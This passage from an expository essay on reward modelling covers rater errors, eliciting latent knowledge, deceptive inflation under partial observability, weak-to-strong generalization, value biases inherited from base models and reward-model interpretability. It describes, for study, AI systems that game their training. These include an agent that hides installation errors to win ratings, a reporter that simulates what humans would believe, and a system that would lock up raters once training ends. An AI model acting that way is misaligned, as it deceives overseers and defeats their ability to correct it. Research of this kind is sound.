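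Wentworth answers with the example of a system that trains in simulation and has an accurate model of its own training. It could lock simulated raters into suits that force them to press the approval button, but it refrains because it reasons that the real raters would mark this down. After training, it can lock up the real raters, and the same reasoning favours doing so. On early rules of conduct, he argues that a system is generally intelligent roughly to the extent that it searches over a model of the world rather than relying on fixed urges. Tyre replies that GPT-4 is fairly general and looks to him more like a pile of overlapping heuristics.

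Tyre also identifies a difficulty for his own side. The system has to generalise from "stabbing is bad" and "shooting is bad" to a principle that covers harms nobody listed. If it generalises further, to a model of the raters who supplied these judgements, the protection is lost. He ends up tentatively persuaded, though he gives limited weight to any argument about what very capable systems will be like.

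They agree that the pressure towards ratings would disappear if raters knew everything, because ratings and happiness would then never differ in training. Wentworth adds that training would then leave open which of the two the system came to want, and that the answer would show only outside training. Both in this case and in training on type A pairs alone, two targets fit the labels equally well, so something other than the labels determines which one the system learns.

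### The human simulator and the direct translator

Paul Christiano had already separated the two outcomes in a 2015 essay on two kinds of generalisation. He imagined two systems that label videos. One predicts which label a person would give, and the other uses a model of the world similar to a person's. They agree on ordinary videos, but not on a video that just offers $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. The system that predicts people may well answer "apple". Christiano thought the search method affects which system developers get. A search for short programs would tend to find the one that predicts people, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the other.

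Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a research problem on a similar distinction in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They describe an AI that protects a diamond in a vault from thieves and includes a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show. To predict the picture correctly after a thief has tampered with the camera, the model must in some sense represent the tampering. The researchers imagine adding a second output, the reporter, which shares the model's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train the reporter on simple cases where people can be confident of the answer.

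This is similar to attaching a readout to a pretrained language model. In both designs, a small addition is trained on people's answers and uses what a much larger model has learned.

Two reporters would do perfectly on the simple cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from what they could see. They give different answers when a thief fools the camera, because a person looking at the image would say the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues note that a single human mistake in the training labels makes training prefer the human simulator, since it copies the mistake. If people never make a mistake, both reporters have the same loss, and it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find.

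The two-feature example behaves the same way. Type B labels contain the raters' mistakes and pull the readout towards approval. Type A labels leave a tie, and the size of each feature determines how it breaks. The example also shows that the tie can break in either direction, and that one can calculate why.

Christiano and colleagues counted a training method as a failure if they could construct one plausible world where it broke the tie incorrectly. Their argument therefore shows that the direct translator is not guaranteed, which is much weaker than showing it to be unlikely. Still, counterexamples were easy to find. One proposal was to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since an honest reporter was expected to use more of it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a dishonest reporter can meet this requirement by using the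 internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a human observer would find possible.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a developer who had to act immediately could train many reporters with different methods and data, including a small amount of extremely careful labelling, and treat an action as suspect if any reporter flags it. The same idea applies to reward models. The two readouts trained only on type A pairs give very different predictions for type B pairs, 85 and 15 percent. Developers could use that difference to identify pairs to examine more closely, but it wouldn't show them which readout is right.

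### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters discussed so far saw the whole response and misjudged it. Lang and colleagues study raters who see only part of what happened but would judge correctly if they saw everything. Raters of AI agents are increasingly in this position, because they don't see some of the agents' work.

In this model, the rater sees a record of a run, forms a belief about what the agent probably did, and chooses between runs according to their expected value under that belief. Developers train a reward model as if the rater had seen the whole run. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns the value a run appears to have, averaged over the rater's beliefs. A policy that fully optimizes this score looks as good to the rater as any policy can.

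The paper's main example is an agent that installs two pieces of software while a rater reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. In one illustration, the second installation fails in two runs, and the agent hides the error in one of them. The rater values the run with the visible error at −4 and the run with the clean log at +1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap of 5 means the rater chooses the run with the hidden failure more than 99 percent of the time.

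When the log omits the second program, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If the rater rarely suspects a hidden failure, training teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues calculated the level of suspicion at which the learned behaviour should change, and in a simulation it changed at the level they predicted.

Too much suspicion from raters also causes problems. In a second example, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and the agent can turn on long, tedious logging that the rater dislikes. The agent learns to produce the log if the rater distrusts silence, and to skip the installation if the rater trusts silence too readily.

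The researchers define deceptive inflation as a policy raising the rater's average overestimate of its work and looking better as a result. In overjustification, a policy lowers the rater's average underestimate but reduces the real value of its work, like a student who spends a whole meeting with a supervisor proving how much work got done and leaves no time to plan the next step. If what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must do at least one of these things, compared with a truly best policy that does not look best to the rater. This theorem covers policies trained to the optimum, which real training rarely reaches, and it assumes a more rational rater than any real one.

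### When feedback determines what raters value

If developers know what the rater believed, they can match each choice to the events the rater believed happened instead of the real ones. Lang and colleagues prove exactly how much of the true values this recovers. The raters' choices depend on the value of each possible run only through averages over the rater's beliefs, so changing the values without changing any of those averages produces identical choices. If the task's structure allows such a change, the true values remain ambiguous even with unlimited data. Otherwise, the choices determine them up to a constant.

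In the example where the agent hides errors, the rater's choices don't determine the value of each outcome. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose a rater who sees that log thinks the two cases equally likely, and success is in fact worth 2 in both. The rater would make the same choices if success were worth −10 without suppression and 14 with it, because the average would still be 2. A policy trained on the values −10 and 14 would suppress errors whenever it could. In the example with silent installations, the feedback does determine the values.

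The researchers also simulated raters with known beliefs, in four settings where standard RLHF taught the agent a bad action. A version of RLHF that accounted for those beliefs found the best action in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of the three to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there too. In the example with silent installations, it chose the ordinary installation for both the trusting and the distrusting rater. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. When there is ambiguity, some of the values compatible with the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

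People don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events inside a computer, so this version of the method is hard to apply. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace sequences with features and describe a rater's belief by how strongly the rater thinks each feature is present. The rating is then a weighted sum of these strengths, much like a readout's score.

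In one example, a child rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The ratings are −3, 1, 0 and 4. Because the stories' feature lists are linearly independent, these four ratings determine the four unknown weights, which are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. In general, feedback determines the true values if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the feature lists the rater has believed in.

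A code reviewer who never notices security holes fails this condition. In Lang and Forré's example, the reviewer rates four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. The ratings then don't depend on how the reviewer feels about vulnerabilities, so even a reward that favours them fits the feedback perfectly. Adding a block whose vulnerability the reviewer notices removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misjudges the first vulnerable block.

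The repair works only if developers know which vulnerability the reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewer values working code at 1 and a vulnerability at −3, so the block with the noticed flaw gets a rating of −2 and the block with the missed flaw gets 1. A method that assumed the reviewer saw both flaws would have two different ratings for the same features. Its best fit would assign a vulnerability −1.5, half the reviewer's actual value of −3.

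Lang and Forré do not expect anyone to write down a rater's beliefs exactly, but they prove that a richer model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Their untested proposal is to build one from the internal features of a large pretrained model. This would use pretrained concepts to represent what raters thought they were judging, whereas an ordinary reward model uses them only to predict the raters' verdict.

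In the two-feature example, belief modelling gives a second explanation of the same labels. Perhaps the raters value only correctness, with a weight of 2.20, and in type B pairs they think there is a 59 percent chance that the welcome answer is the correct one. The expected difference in correctness is then −0.18, and 2.20 × −0.18 gives the observed log-odds of about −0.41. Or perhaps they know which answer is correct and put a weight of 1.30 on hearing what they like. In the first case, the score should have a weight of 0 on welcome. In the second, a developer has to decide whether the 1.30 is a bias to remove or a preference to respect. Lang and colleagues note from earlier work that a person's choices alone are not enough to learn both their values and how they choose, so any method needs some further assumption.

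## When concepts from pretraining outweigh rater errors

The derivations so far assume enough labels to fit every habit of the raters exactly. Real preference data are finite and noisy, and a reward model starts from a language model that already represents many concepts. Training will therefore arguably settle on a concept the model represents strongly, such as correctness, and never pick up the finer pattern of raters' mistakes. The two-feature example gave this some support, since the larger feature accounted for nine-tenths of the score gap in a readout trained only on pairs where the two features coincide.

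This defence works only if the raters' mistakes are weak or rare enough for the pretrained concept to outweigh them, and if the concept that pretraining makes strong is the intended one.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose 90 percent of careful raters would choose response A over response B, but misclicks and inattention flip 20 percent of the labels at random. The recorded share for A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The best-fitting score gap falls from ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05, and A still ranks above B. In general, if chance flips a share e of the labels, the recorded share p′ relates to the careful share p by

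p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below one half, every pair keeps the same winner.

With three responses, the shrinkage is a little uneven. If raters choose A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they choose A over C 98.8 percent of the time. After the flips, the score gaps for A over B and B over C are each 1.05, which add up to 2.09 before rounding, but the recorded share for A over C is 79.3 percent, a gap of only 1.34. No scores fit all three pairs exactly. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit keeps the same order, with gaps of about 0.82 between A and B and between B and C. This result assumes a similar error rate on all prompts. If careless errors are more common on difficult prompts, scores shrink more there, which can change how the readout ranks pairs unlike any in the data.

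Random errors also waste data, though experiments suggest that reward models tolerate many of them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models after making a share of their training labels arbitrary. With 25 percent arbitrary labels, accuracy was 80.4 percent on RewardBench and 65.5 percent on RM-Bench, two public test sets for reward models. With 50 percent, it was 75.7 and 62.9 percent. With 100 percent, it fell to 53.2 and 45.2 percent, close to guessing.

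Systematic errors, unlike random ones, do not average out with more labels. If 60 percent of raters choose a flattering response, a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.41 score gap in its favour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that this applies to errors caused by raters' state when they judge. Such errors push choices in a consistent direction, concentrate on prompts where a rater's state affects judgement, and can be correlated across raters who work under the same conditions. In one illustration, the bias moves a choice from 50 to 53 percent, which adds a score gap of 0.12. The paper predicts that reward models will learn this bias, but it bases the prediction on Bradley–Terry arithmetic and results from other kinds of supervised learning more than on measurements of reward models.

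The overall error rate is a poor measure of the damage that rater errors do. Suppose the correct answer is unwelcome in 5 percent of pairs, and raters choose wrongly in 60 percent of those pairs and 10 percent of the others. Only 12.5 percent of the labels are wrong, fewer than in the example with random flips. But a reward model that fits these labels ranks the wrong answer first in every pair where the correct answer is unwelcome.

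### Using human values to predict the labels

John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* describes how a learner might end up aimed at the intended concept despite flawed data. He begins with a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model contains their values in the sense that it can predict everything they do, but using those values as a target would require a map from molecules to values, which he calls an embedding.

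Neural networks seem to do better than the molecular simulation. Networks that learn only to predict often represent "tree" with a single neuron or a direction among a few neurons. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about an object that still matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree gets lost in the noise of the air, while other facts about the tree still affect distant things. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gives about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values.

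Any data about what people want are only a proxy for their values. Wentworth expects that even a little data is usually enough for a learner to tell the proxy from the values themselves. But if the data are so noisy that human values explain them about as well as the actual rating process does, a learner that can use a pretrained model may predict the labels with that model's representation of human values. It would then be using human values "as a proxy for our proxy", as Wentworth puts it, and might never find that a model of the raters would do better.

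The data must contain enough information to single out human values but not enough to reveal the rating process, and Wentworth says this window may not exist. A rough calculation shows what the size of the window depends on. Suppose the correct answer is unwelcome in one pair in a hundred, and raters choose it 40 percent of the time in those pairs and 90 percent of the time in the rest. Suppose also that pretraining leads a learner to favor, by 20,000 to 1, the hypothesis that labels depend only on correctness over the hypothesis that they also depend on whether the answer is welcome.

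Correctness predicts the labels far better than a coin flip does, so about 28 labels are enough to overcome odds of that size against it. The fuller explanation gains only 0.0074 in log-likelihood per label on average, so it needs about 1,300 labels to overcome its disadvantage. About 13 of those involve an unwelcome correct answer. Between about 28 and 1,300 labels, the learner relies on correctness. If the error affects one pair in ten thousand, the upper limit is about 130,000 labels.

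Gradient descent does not literally weigh explanations by odds, so these figures only indicate scale. Developers commonly train reward models on tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. With that much data, a common rater error such as rewarding flattery quickly outweighs the concepts from pretraining, but those concepts may still outweigh rare errors.

Commenters on the essay raised a harder problem. A system that predicts human text well probably has a concept of human values, but it also has concepts of what various groups of people say about values, and those should match human-written labels even better. Wentworth agreed, and said this was more or less the reason for his second estimate, a 10 to 20 percent chance of success by this path given a simple embedding. The pretrained concept of flattery that Vennemeyer and colleagues isolated poses the same kind of problem, since a readout can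 use it as easily as it uses honesty.

Wentworth gives the whole path about a 10 percent chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. The failure he most expects is that developers would keep the systems that appear to work, and so select for appearance. He still rates the path above some more elaborate proposals, because a system that ended up pursuing a basically correct model of human values could help design its successors without passing on an error at each step.

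### The dispute over noisy labels

Zack M. Davis discusses rater error in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia accepts the philosophical argument that systematic errors in human ratings could favour a system that games its training, but she cannot reconcile it with experiments in which neural networks learn well from mostly bad labels. If those experiments are a guide, she argues, biased ratings should slightly reduce performance, not cause human extinction as Doomimir expects.

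Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks still classified more than 90 percent of test images correctly when the training data had 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. With ten digits, about ten of every hundred random labels are right by chance, so for each clean example the correct digit appears about 11 times and each wrong digit about 10 times. It is impressive that the networks found such a small majority, but the majority was still for the correct answer.

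Simplicia states this condition herself, and Davis's critics focused on it. In the discussion, one critic noted that when the experimenters biased the noise towards particular wrong digits, accuracy stayed near 90 percent while the correct label was slightly ahead, but dropped to about 50 percent when one wrong label tied with it. If the wrong label were ahead, the network would be expected to give the wrong answer. A preference label has only two options, so once more than half of the raters make the same mistake on some kind of pair, the reward model's training data favour the mistake.

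A defender of Simplicia's position replied that labelling ones as sevens a large minority of the time is already a regular, easily described error, and that the networks still mostly classified the digits correctly. The critic answered that this result comes from how researchers measure accuracy. A network that sees ones labelled as sevens 20 percent of the time probably learns to give "seven" a probability of about 20 percent when shown a one. Its top guess is still "one", so its measured accuracy does not change.

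The gap between two responses' scores matters more for a reward model than for a digit classifier, because the policy trains on the score. If the share of raters who choose flattery rises from 10 to 40 percent, the honest response still ranks first, but its lead falls from 2.20 to 0.41. A policy could make up that smaller difference with another feature the readout rewards, such as a more confident tone.

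Simplicia's other example is a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right-hand edge of each level, where the coin always was in training, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. She takes this as a sign that a little varied data can correct a wrong lesson. This sensitivity to a few examples is also a risk in RLHF, because raters are most likely to be wrong on the few pairs that separate honesty from approval. Doomimir says he has empirical evidence that training on examples will not work for "goodness", but he is interrupted before he can present it.

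### Strong models with weak supervisors

A more direct test needs labels with known mistakes and a stronger model that might see through them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set one up at OpenAI and first released the results in 2023. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the larger model recovered:

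(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, it has recovered half the gap.

Strong students generally did better than their weak supervisors. Plain fine-tuning left them well short of the ceiling, so Burns and colleagues added a loss term that encourages the strong model to be confident even when it disagrees with the supervisor. With this term and a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. But OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization*, a summary for a general audience, reports that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data, the case closest to a reward model. The researchers concluded that techniques like RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

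The researchers also warn that the strong model's abilities may be artificially easy to draw out in their setting, because its pretraining text already contained examples of human-level performance. This seriously limits predictions about superhuman systems. It matters less for today's reward models, since the hopeful view is that pretraining on human text has already supplied the concept.

People disagree about how much of the student's remaining error came from copying the supervisor. A critic in the discussion of Davis's dialogue estimated from the published charts that the weak supervisor was right about 60 percent of the time on the language tasks, and that the student agreed with roughly 70 percent of its mistakes. Shared mistakes would then account for about 28 of the student's 34 percentage points of error. Another participant objected that two models trained on correct labels would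 also fail on many of the same hard questions, and that larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often. The same participant thought the best reason for caution was in one of the paper's appendices, where the strong model overfitted badly when the weak labels' errors were easy to predict, as errors that favor flattery probably are.

Later theory mostly attributes the student's advantage to something that stops it from learning the supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites work in which the student gains because it cannot fit those mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, including heavier regularisation and stopping training before the student has fully learned the errors. If these accounts are right, training a large reward model to convergence on plentiful labels weakens its protection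 against rater errors.

Two further accounts involve pretraining. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in a simplified nonlinear model that a student can learn easy, task-specific features from its teacher and use its own broader pretraining for harder features that the teacher cannot capture. This is close to what Wentworth hoped for. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60 percent accuracy can learn from a 70 percent teacher and reach 75 percent. It focuses on complementary knowledge, meaning things that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Such knowledge cannot help with mistakes that both models make.

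*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports a less favourable result. Its fine-tuned strong models learned to copy the weak model's mistakes, and the weak model's accuracy limited theirs.

In the most relevant follow-up for reward models, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a reward model of 1 to 2 billion parameters to label preference pairs, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. They tested the larger model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

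Gains on the original dataset often failed to carry over to other datasets. A Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its weak teacher by 1.48 percentage points on that data, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. A student trained with the confidence term on a third dataset recovered 1,537.5 percent of the gap between teacher and ceiling, which was possible only because the two were almost level. That student did slightly worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data.

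Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels was pulling the hidden states away from generally useful features and towards peculiarities of one dataset, so they penalized the distance between the student's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. By default the penalty applies to the last layer, which feeds the readout. With the penalty, a student trained on UltraFeedback beat its weak teacher by 4.41 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data, compared with 0.60 without it. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but in one case a student trained with it scored 2.61 points below its teacher on unfamiliar data.

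These experiments use the datasets' preference labels as the correct answers, so they can show whether a strong reward model avoids a weaker one's errors, but not whether it avoids the human raters' errors. If raters in every dataset favour flattery, a strong model that also favours it will look accurate.

### Keeping the pretrained hidden states

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, had already tried another way of protecting pretrained features. A new readout starts from random weights, and earlier work suggested that training such a layer together with the backbone can distort the features underneath it. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the layer that predicts the next word and trained it alongside the readout, on the same hidden states, with the combined loss

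total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

The simplest version of the text-generation loss, which was also the most stable, rewards the model for assigning high probability to the chosen responses. To keep both losses low, the model's hidden states must remain usable for generating text.

The researchers compared their model with an ordinary reward model and with one that trained only a small nonlinear layer on top of a frozen backbone. All three started from an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The table gives each model's score on unseen pairs from the training collection and on two outside tests. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench consists of human judgements of chat responses.

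| Training labels | Reward model | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text-generation loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

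Keeping the hidden states close to their original use helped most on HHH-Alignment, where it beat the ordinary model by 6 to 8 points. Gains were larger when labels were scarce. This is good evidence that pretraining contributes something preference labels alone do not teach.

The reward model with a frozen backbone is a problem for the strongest version of the hopeful view. It did better than chance but came last in all six comparisons, and ten times as many labels did not improve it on the training collection. The limit was apparently how much of what raters wanted a small layer could extract from the pretrained hidden states, not the number of labels. A model larger than this one, which has 2 billion parameters, might do much better with its backbone frozen.

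Yang and colleagues also tested random errors by flipping 25 percent of 20,000 training labels. They used each reward model to pick the best of many responses and to train a policy, then scored the results with a separate reward model that stood in for the truth. Most of the reward models showed worse over-optimisation than with clean labels, but the one with the text-generation loss remained robust. So random errors preserve the order of the scores only when labels are plentiful, because with 20,000 labels a flexible reward model can fit individual mistakes. The scoring model was trained on the whole collection, so this experiment could not detect systematic errors in the collection either.

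### What reward models inherit from their base models

The benefit of protecting pretrained features depends on how useful those features are. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined what the base model contributes, using ten leading reward models from RewardBench with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Six were built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2.

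Their method comes from *Reward model interpretability via optimal and pessimal tokens*, a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers. It gives a reward model a short question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and has the model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The ranking shows which answers score highest without sampling responses from a policy. In that paper, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The choice of base model accounted for about 27 percent of the variance in the differences between the ten models' rankings.

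For the 2026 paper, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The ten models ranked 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect something like a view of what is good. The difference was medium-sized (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or less than half a standard deviation). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens for the best thing, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words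 and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. With a second word list, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. These results were less consistent when the question was about the worst thing.

The same difference was present before any reward training. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that a small Llama and a small Gemma model gave to 82 of the nouns, both in the instruction-trained versions and in the versions that had only been pretrained.

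They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward model in its own right, using a log ratio of the kind that lets a language model's probabilities serve as a score. A plain log ratio gives large values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it:

score = ½(p + q)(ln q − ln p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gave "Love" a probability of 0.5 and Llama gave it 0.1, the score would be −0.48. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama would score less than 0.00001. In the actual comparison of the two small models, which covered about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and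 the gap tended to widen with model size.

Developers of the ten public reward models had used different data and methods, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained new reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same labels, Bradley–Terry loss and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant without closing. The labels moved the models closer together by raising the Gemma model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama model's scores for communion words such as "families".

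The number of labels mattered more than their source. The researchers trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection and found that it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference. A third base model, Qwen, favoured communion words even more than Gemma did. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during training and persisted even with the most data they tried.

The experiment supports part of the defence. Two reward models trained on the same labels scored answers differently, so the labels did not fully determine the scores. The base model also influenced them, but its influence shrank with more labels, as Wentworth's window would suggest.

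But the developers did not intend the preferences that came from the base model. No developer chose Llama in order to reward freedom over love, and raters' choices cannot explain a difference between two models trained on identical choices. At least one of the two therefore departs from what those raters wanted because of how Meta or Google trained its base model. The mechanism that could keep a readout on honesty when raters reward flattery could also keep it on a preference that nobody checked for.

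Single words are a narrow test, since reward models are normally used to score longer responses. Christian and colleagues report that longer responses in their 2025 work showed the same qualitative patterns, but they call this evidence preliminary. Their controlled experiment also tested only two themes, agency and communion, which are both respectable values. The result does not show that a base model would override raters on a question like 18 − 12, where pretraining presumably favours the right answer.

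The comparison also includes versions of Yang and colleagues' reward models built on Llama and Gemma. These still showed a large gap between agency and communion after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, several times the amount that had reduced it in the controlled experiment. Christian and colleagues suggest that the text-generation loss may be responsible, because it preserves the base model's hidden states, though they have not tested this separately. If so, the technique that improved accuracy on unfamiliar data by preserving pretrained concepts also preserved the base model's preferences among values.

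## What trained reward models respond to

Derivations from labels and experiments on pretrained concepts predict what a readout should measure. Researchers can also examine a trained reward model directly. Its score is a weighted sum of the values in its hidden state, so they can split that state into parts and calculate how much each part adds to the score.

### Splitting the score into features

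A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one text. Each feature has its own direction in hidden-state space, and researchers name it by reading the texts that activate it most.

If feature i is active with strength f_i and has direction d_i, the autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

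where c is a constant vector. Taking the product with w gives the formula that Nadaf builds into the reward-lens library:

r ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·c + b

One unit of feature i adds w·d_i to the score. This amount is the same for every text, so researchers can rank thousands of features by it without running the model again. In the earlier example of a readout trained on both types of pair, the products would be 0.90 for correctness and 1.30 for welcome, and the bias toward welcome would be obvious.

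The ranking must include activation strengths, because a feature with a large product matters little if it is rarely active. The formula is approximate because an autoencoder never rebuilds the hidden state perfectly, and the lost part may affect the score. Nadaf's library includes the calculation, but his 2026 paper lists running it on a real reward model as the next experiment. The tests he ran use simpler methods.

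### Two open reward models

Nadaf examined Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, both built on Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Skywork-Reward has one standard readout. ArmoRM scores 19 qualities and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single w. Nadaf used the average of its 19 directions instead. He ran both models on about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, grouped under helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

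To find where the preference forms, he applied w to the hidden state after every layer and recorded the layer where the score gap between the two responses first reached half its final size. In Skywork-Reward, that layer was 90 to 93 percent of the way through the network in every group. In ArmoRM, it was 64 to 78 percent of the way through and varied far more from pair to pair.

However, training fits w only to the last layer. An earlier layer could separate good responses from bad ones along a different direction, as the middle layers of Vennemeyer and colleagues' model separated genuine from false agreement, and this test would miss it. The late figure for Skywork-Reward therefore shows where the information lines up with w, which may be many layers after the model first represents it.

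Nadaf also measured the cosine between w and six concept directions, which he computed from the last layer.

| Concept direction | Cosine with w, Skywork-Reward | Cosine with w, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.080 |

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so the Skywork-Reward values are far above chance. But a cosine of 0.34 means that the agreement direction accounts for only about 12 percent of the squared length of w. In the table, w also lines up with both confidence and hedging, though these are close to opposites. The six directions probably share a component, perhaps because the examples with each quality were fuller or better written than those without it, and part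 of every cosine may come from that component.

Nadaf also ran a causal check, adding each direction to the hidden state in varying amounts, but this repeats the cosine measurement and adds no independent evidence. Skywork-Reward's score rose almost linearly, by 1.00 per unit of agreement and 0.71 per unit of hedging. Adding α units of a direction v to the final hidden state changes the score of a linear readout with weights w by α(w·v), so the rise has to be linear, apart from the effect of a normalisation step just before the readout. All six slopes are between 2.8 and 3.0 times the matching cosine, as they would be if the multiplier were the length of w.

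Nadaf tested Skywork-Reward on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one respect. The model gave lower scores to longer and more confident versions, even though w lines up with the verbosity and confidence directions. It also strongly penalised flattering agreement with a false claim. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery, which is possible, but each test used only two or three pairs.

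### Shares of the score and causal effects

A hidden state is also the sum of what each layer's components add to it. In these models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Multiplying w by a component's output gives that component's share of the score. In both reward models, the final feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 helpfulness, safety and correctness pairs.

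Nadaf then tested whether components with a large share also have a large causal effect. For one pair in each of those groups, he replaced the output of each of the 64 components on the preferred response with its output on the rejected response and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between share and effect, which would be 1 if the two rankings matched, averaged −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On the Skywork-Reward helpfulness pair, the final feed-forward block had the largest share, 5.60 points, but almost no effect when replaced, while the feed-forward block in the first layer had an effect of 30.31.

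These averages come from three pairs per model, and the individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to +0.125. The effect of replacing that block, 30.31, is almost five times the typical gap of 6.4 between the two responses in a helpfulness pair, so the replacement probably disrupted the model's processing of the text and did much more than remove a preference.

The result for the final block is also questionable. Nadaf attributes weak effects in late layers to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network compensate for what he replaced. But only the normalisation step and the readout follow the final block, so no later part could compensate. A likelier cause is that his procedure copies outputs position by position from the start of the text. The readout uses only the last token, and when the two responses differ in length, that token can keep its original value or receive one from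 the middle of the other response.

So the two averages are poor estimates of how much shares and effects differ. The general warning still holds, because a share describes one finished calculation, while an effect describes what would happen if something in it changed.

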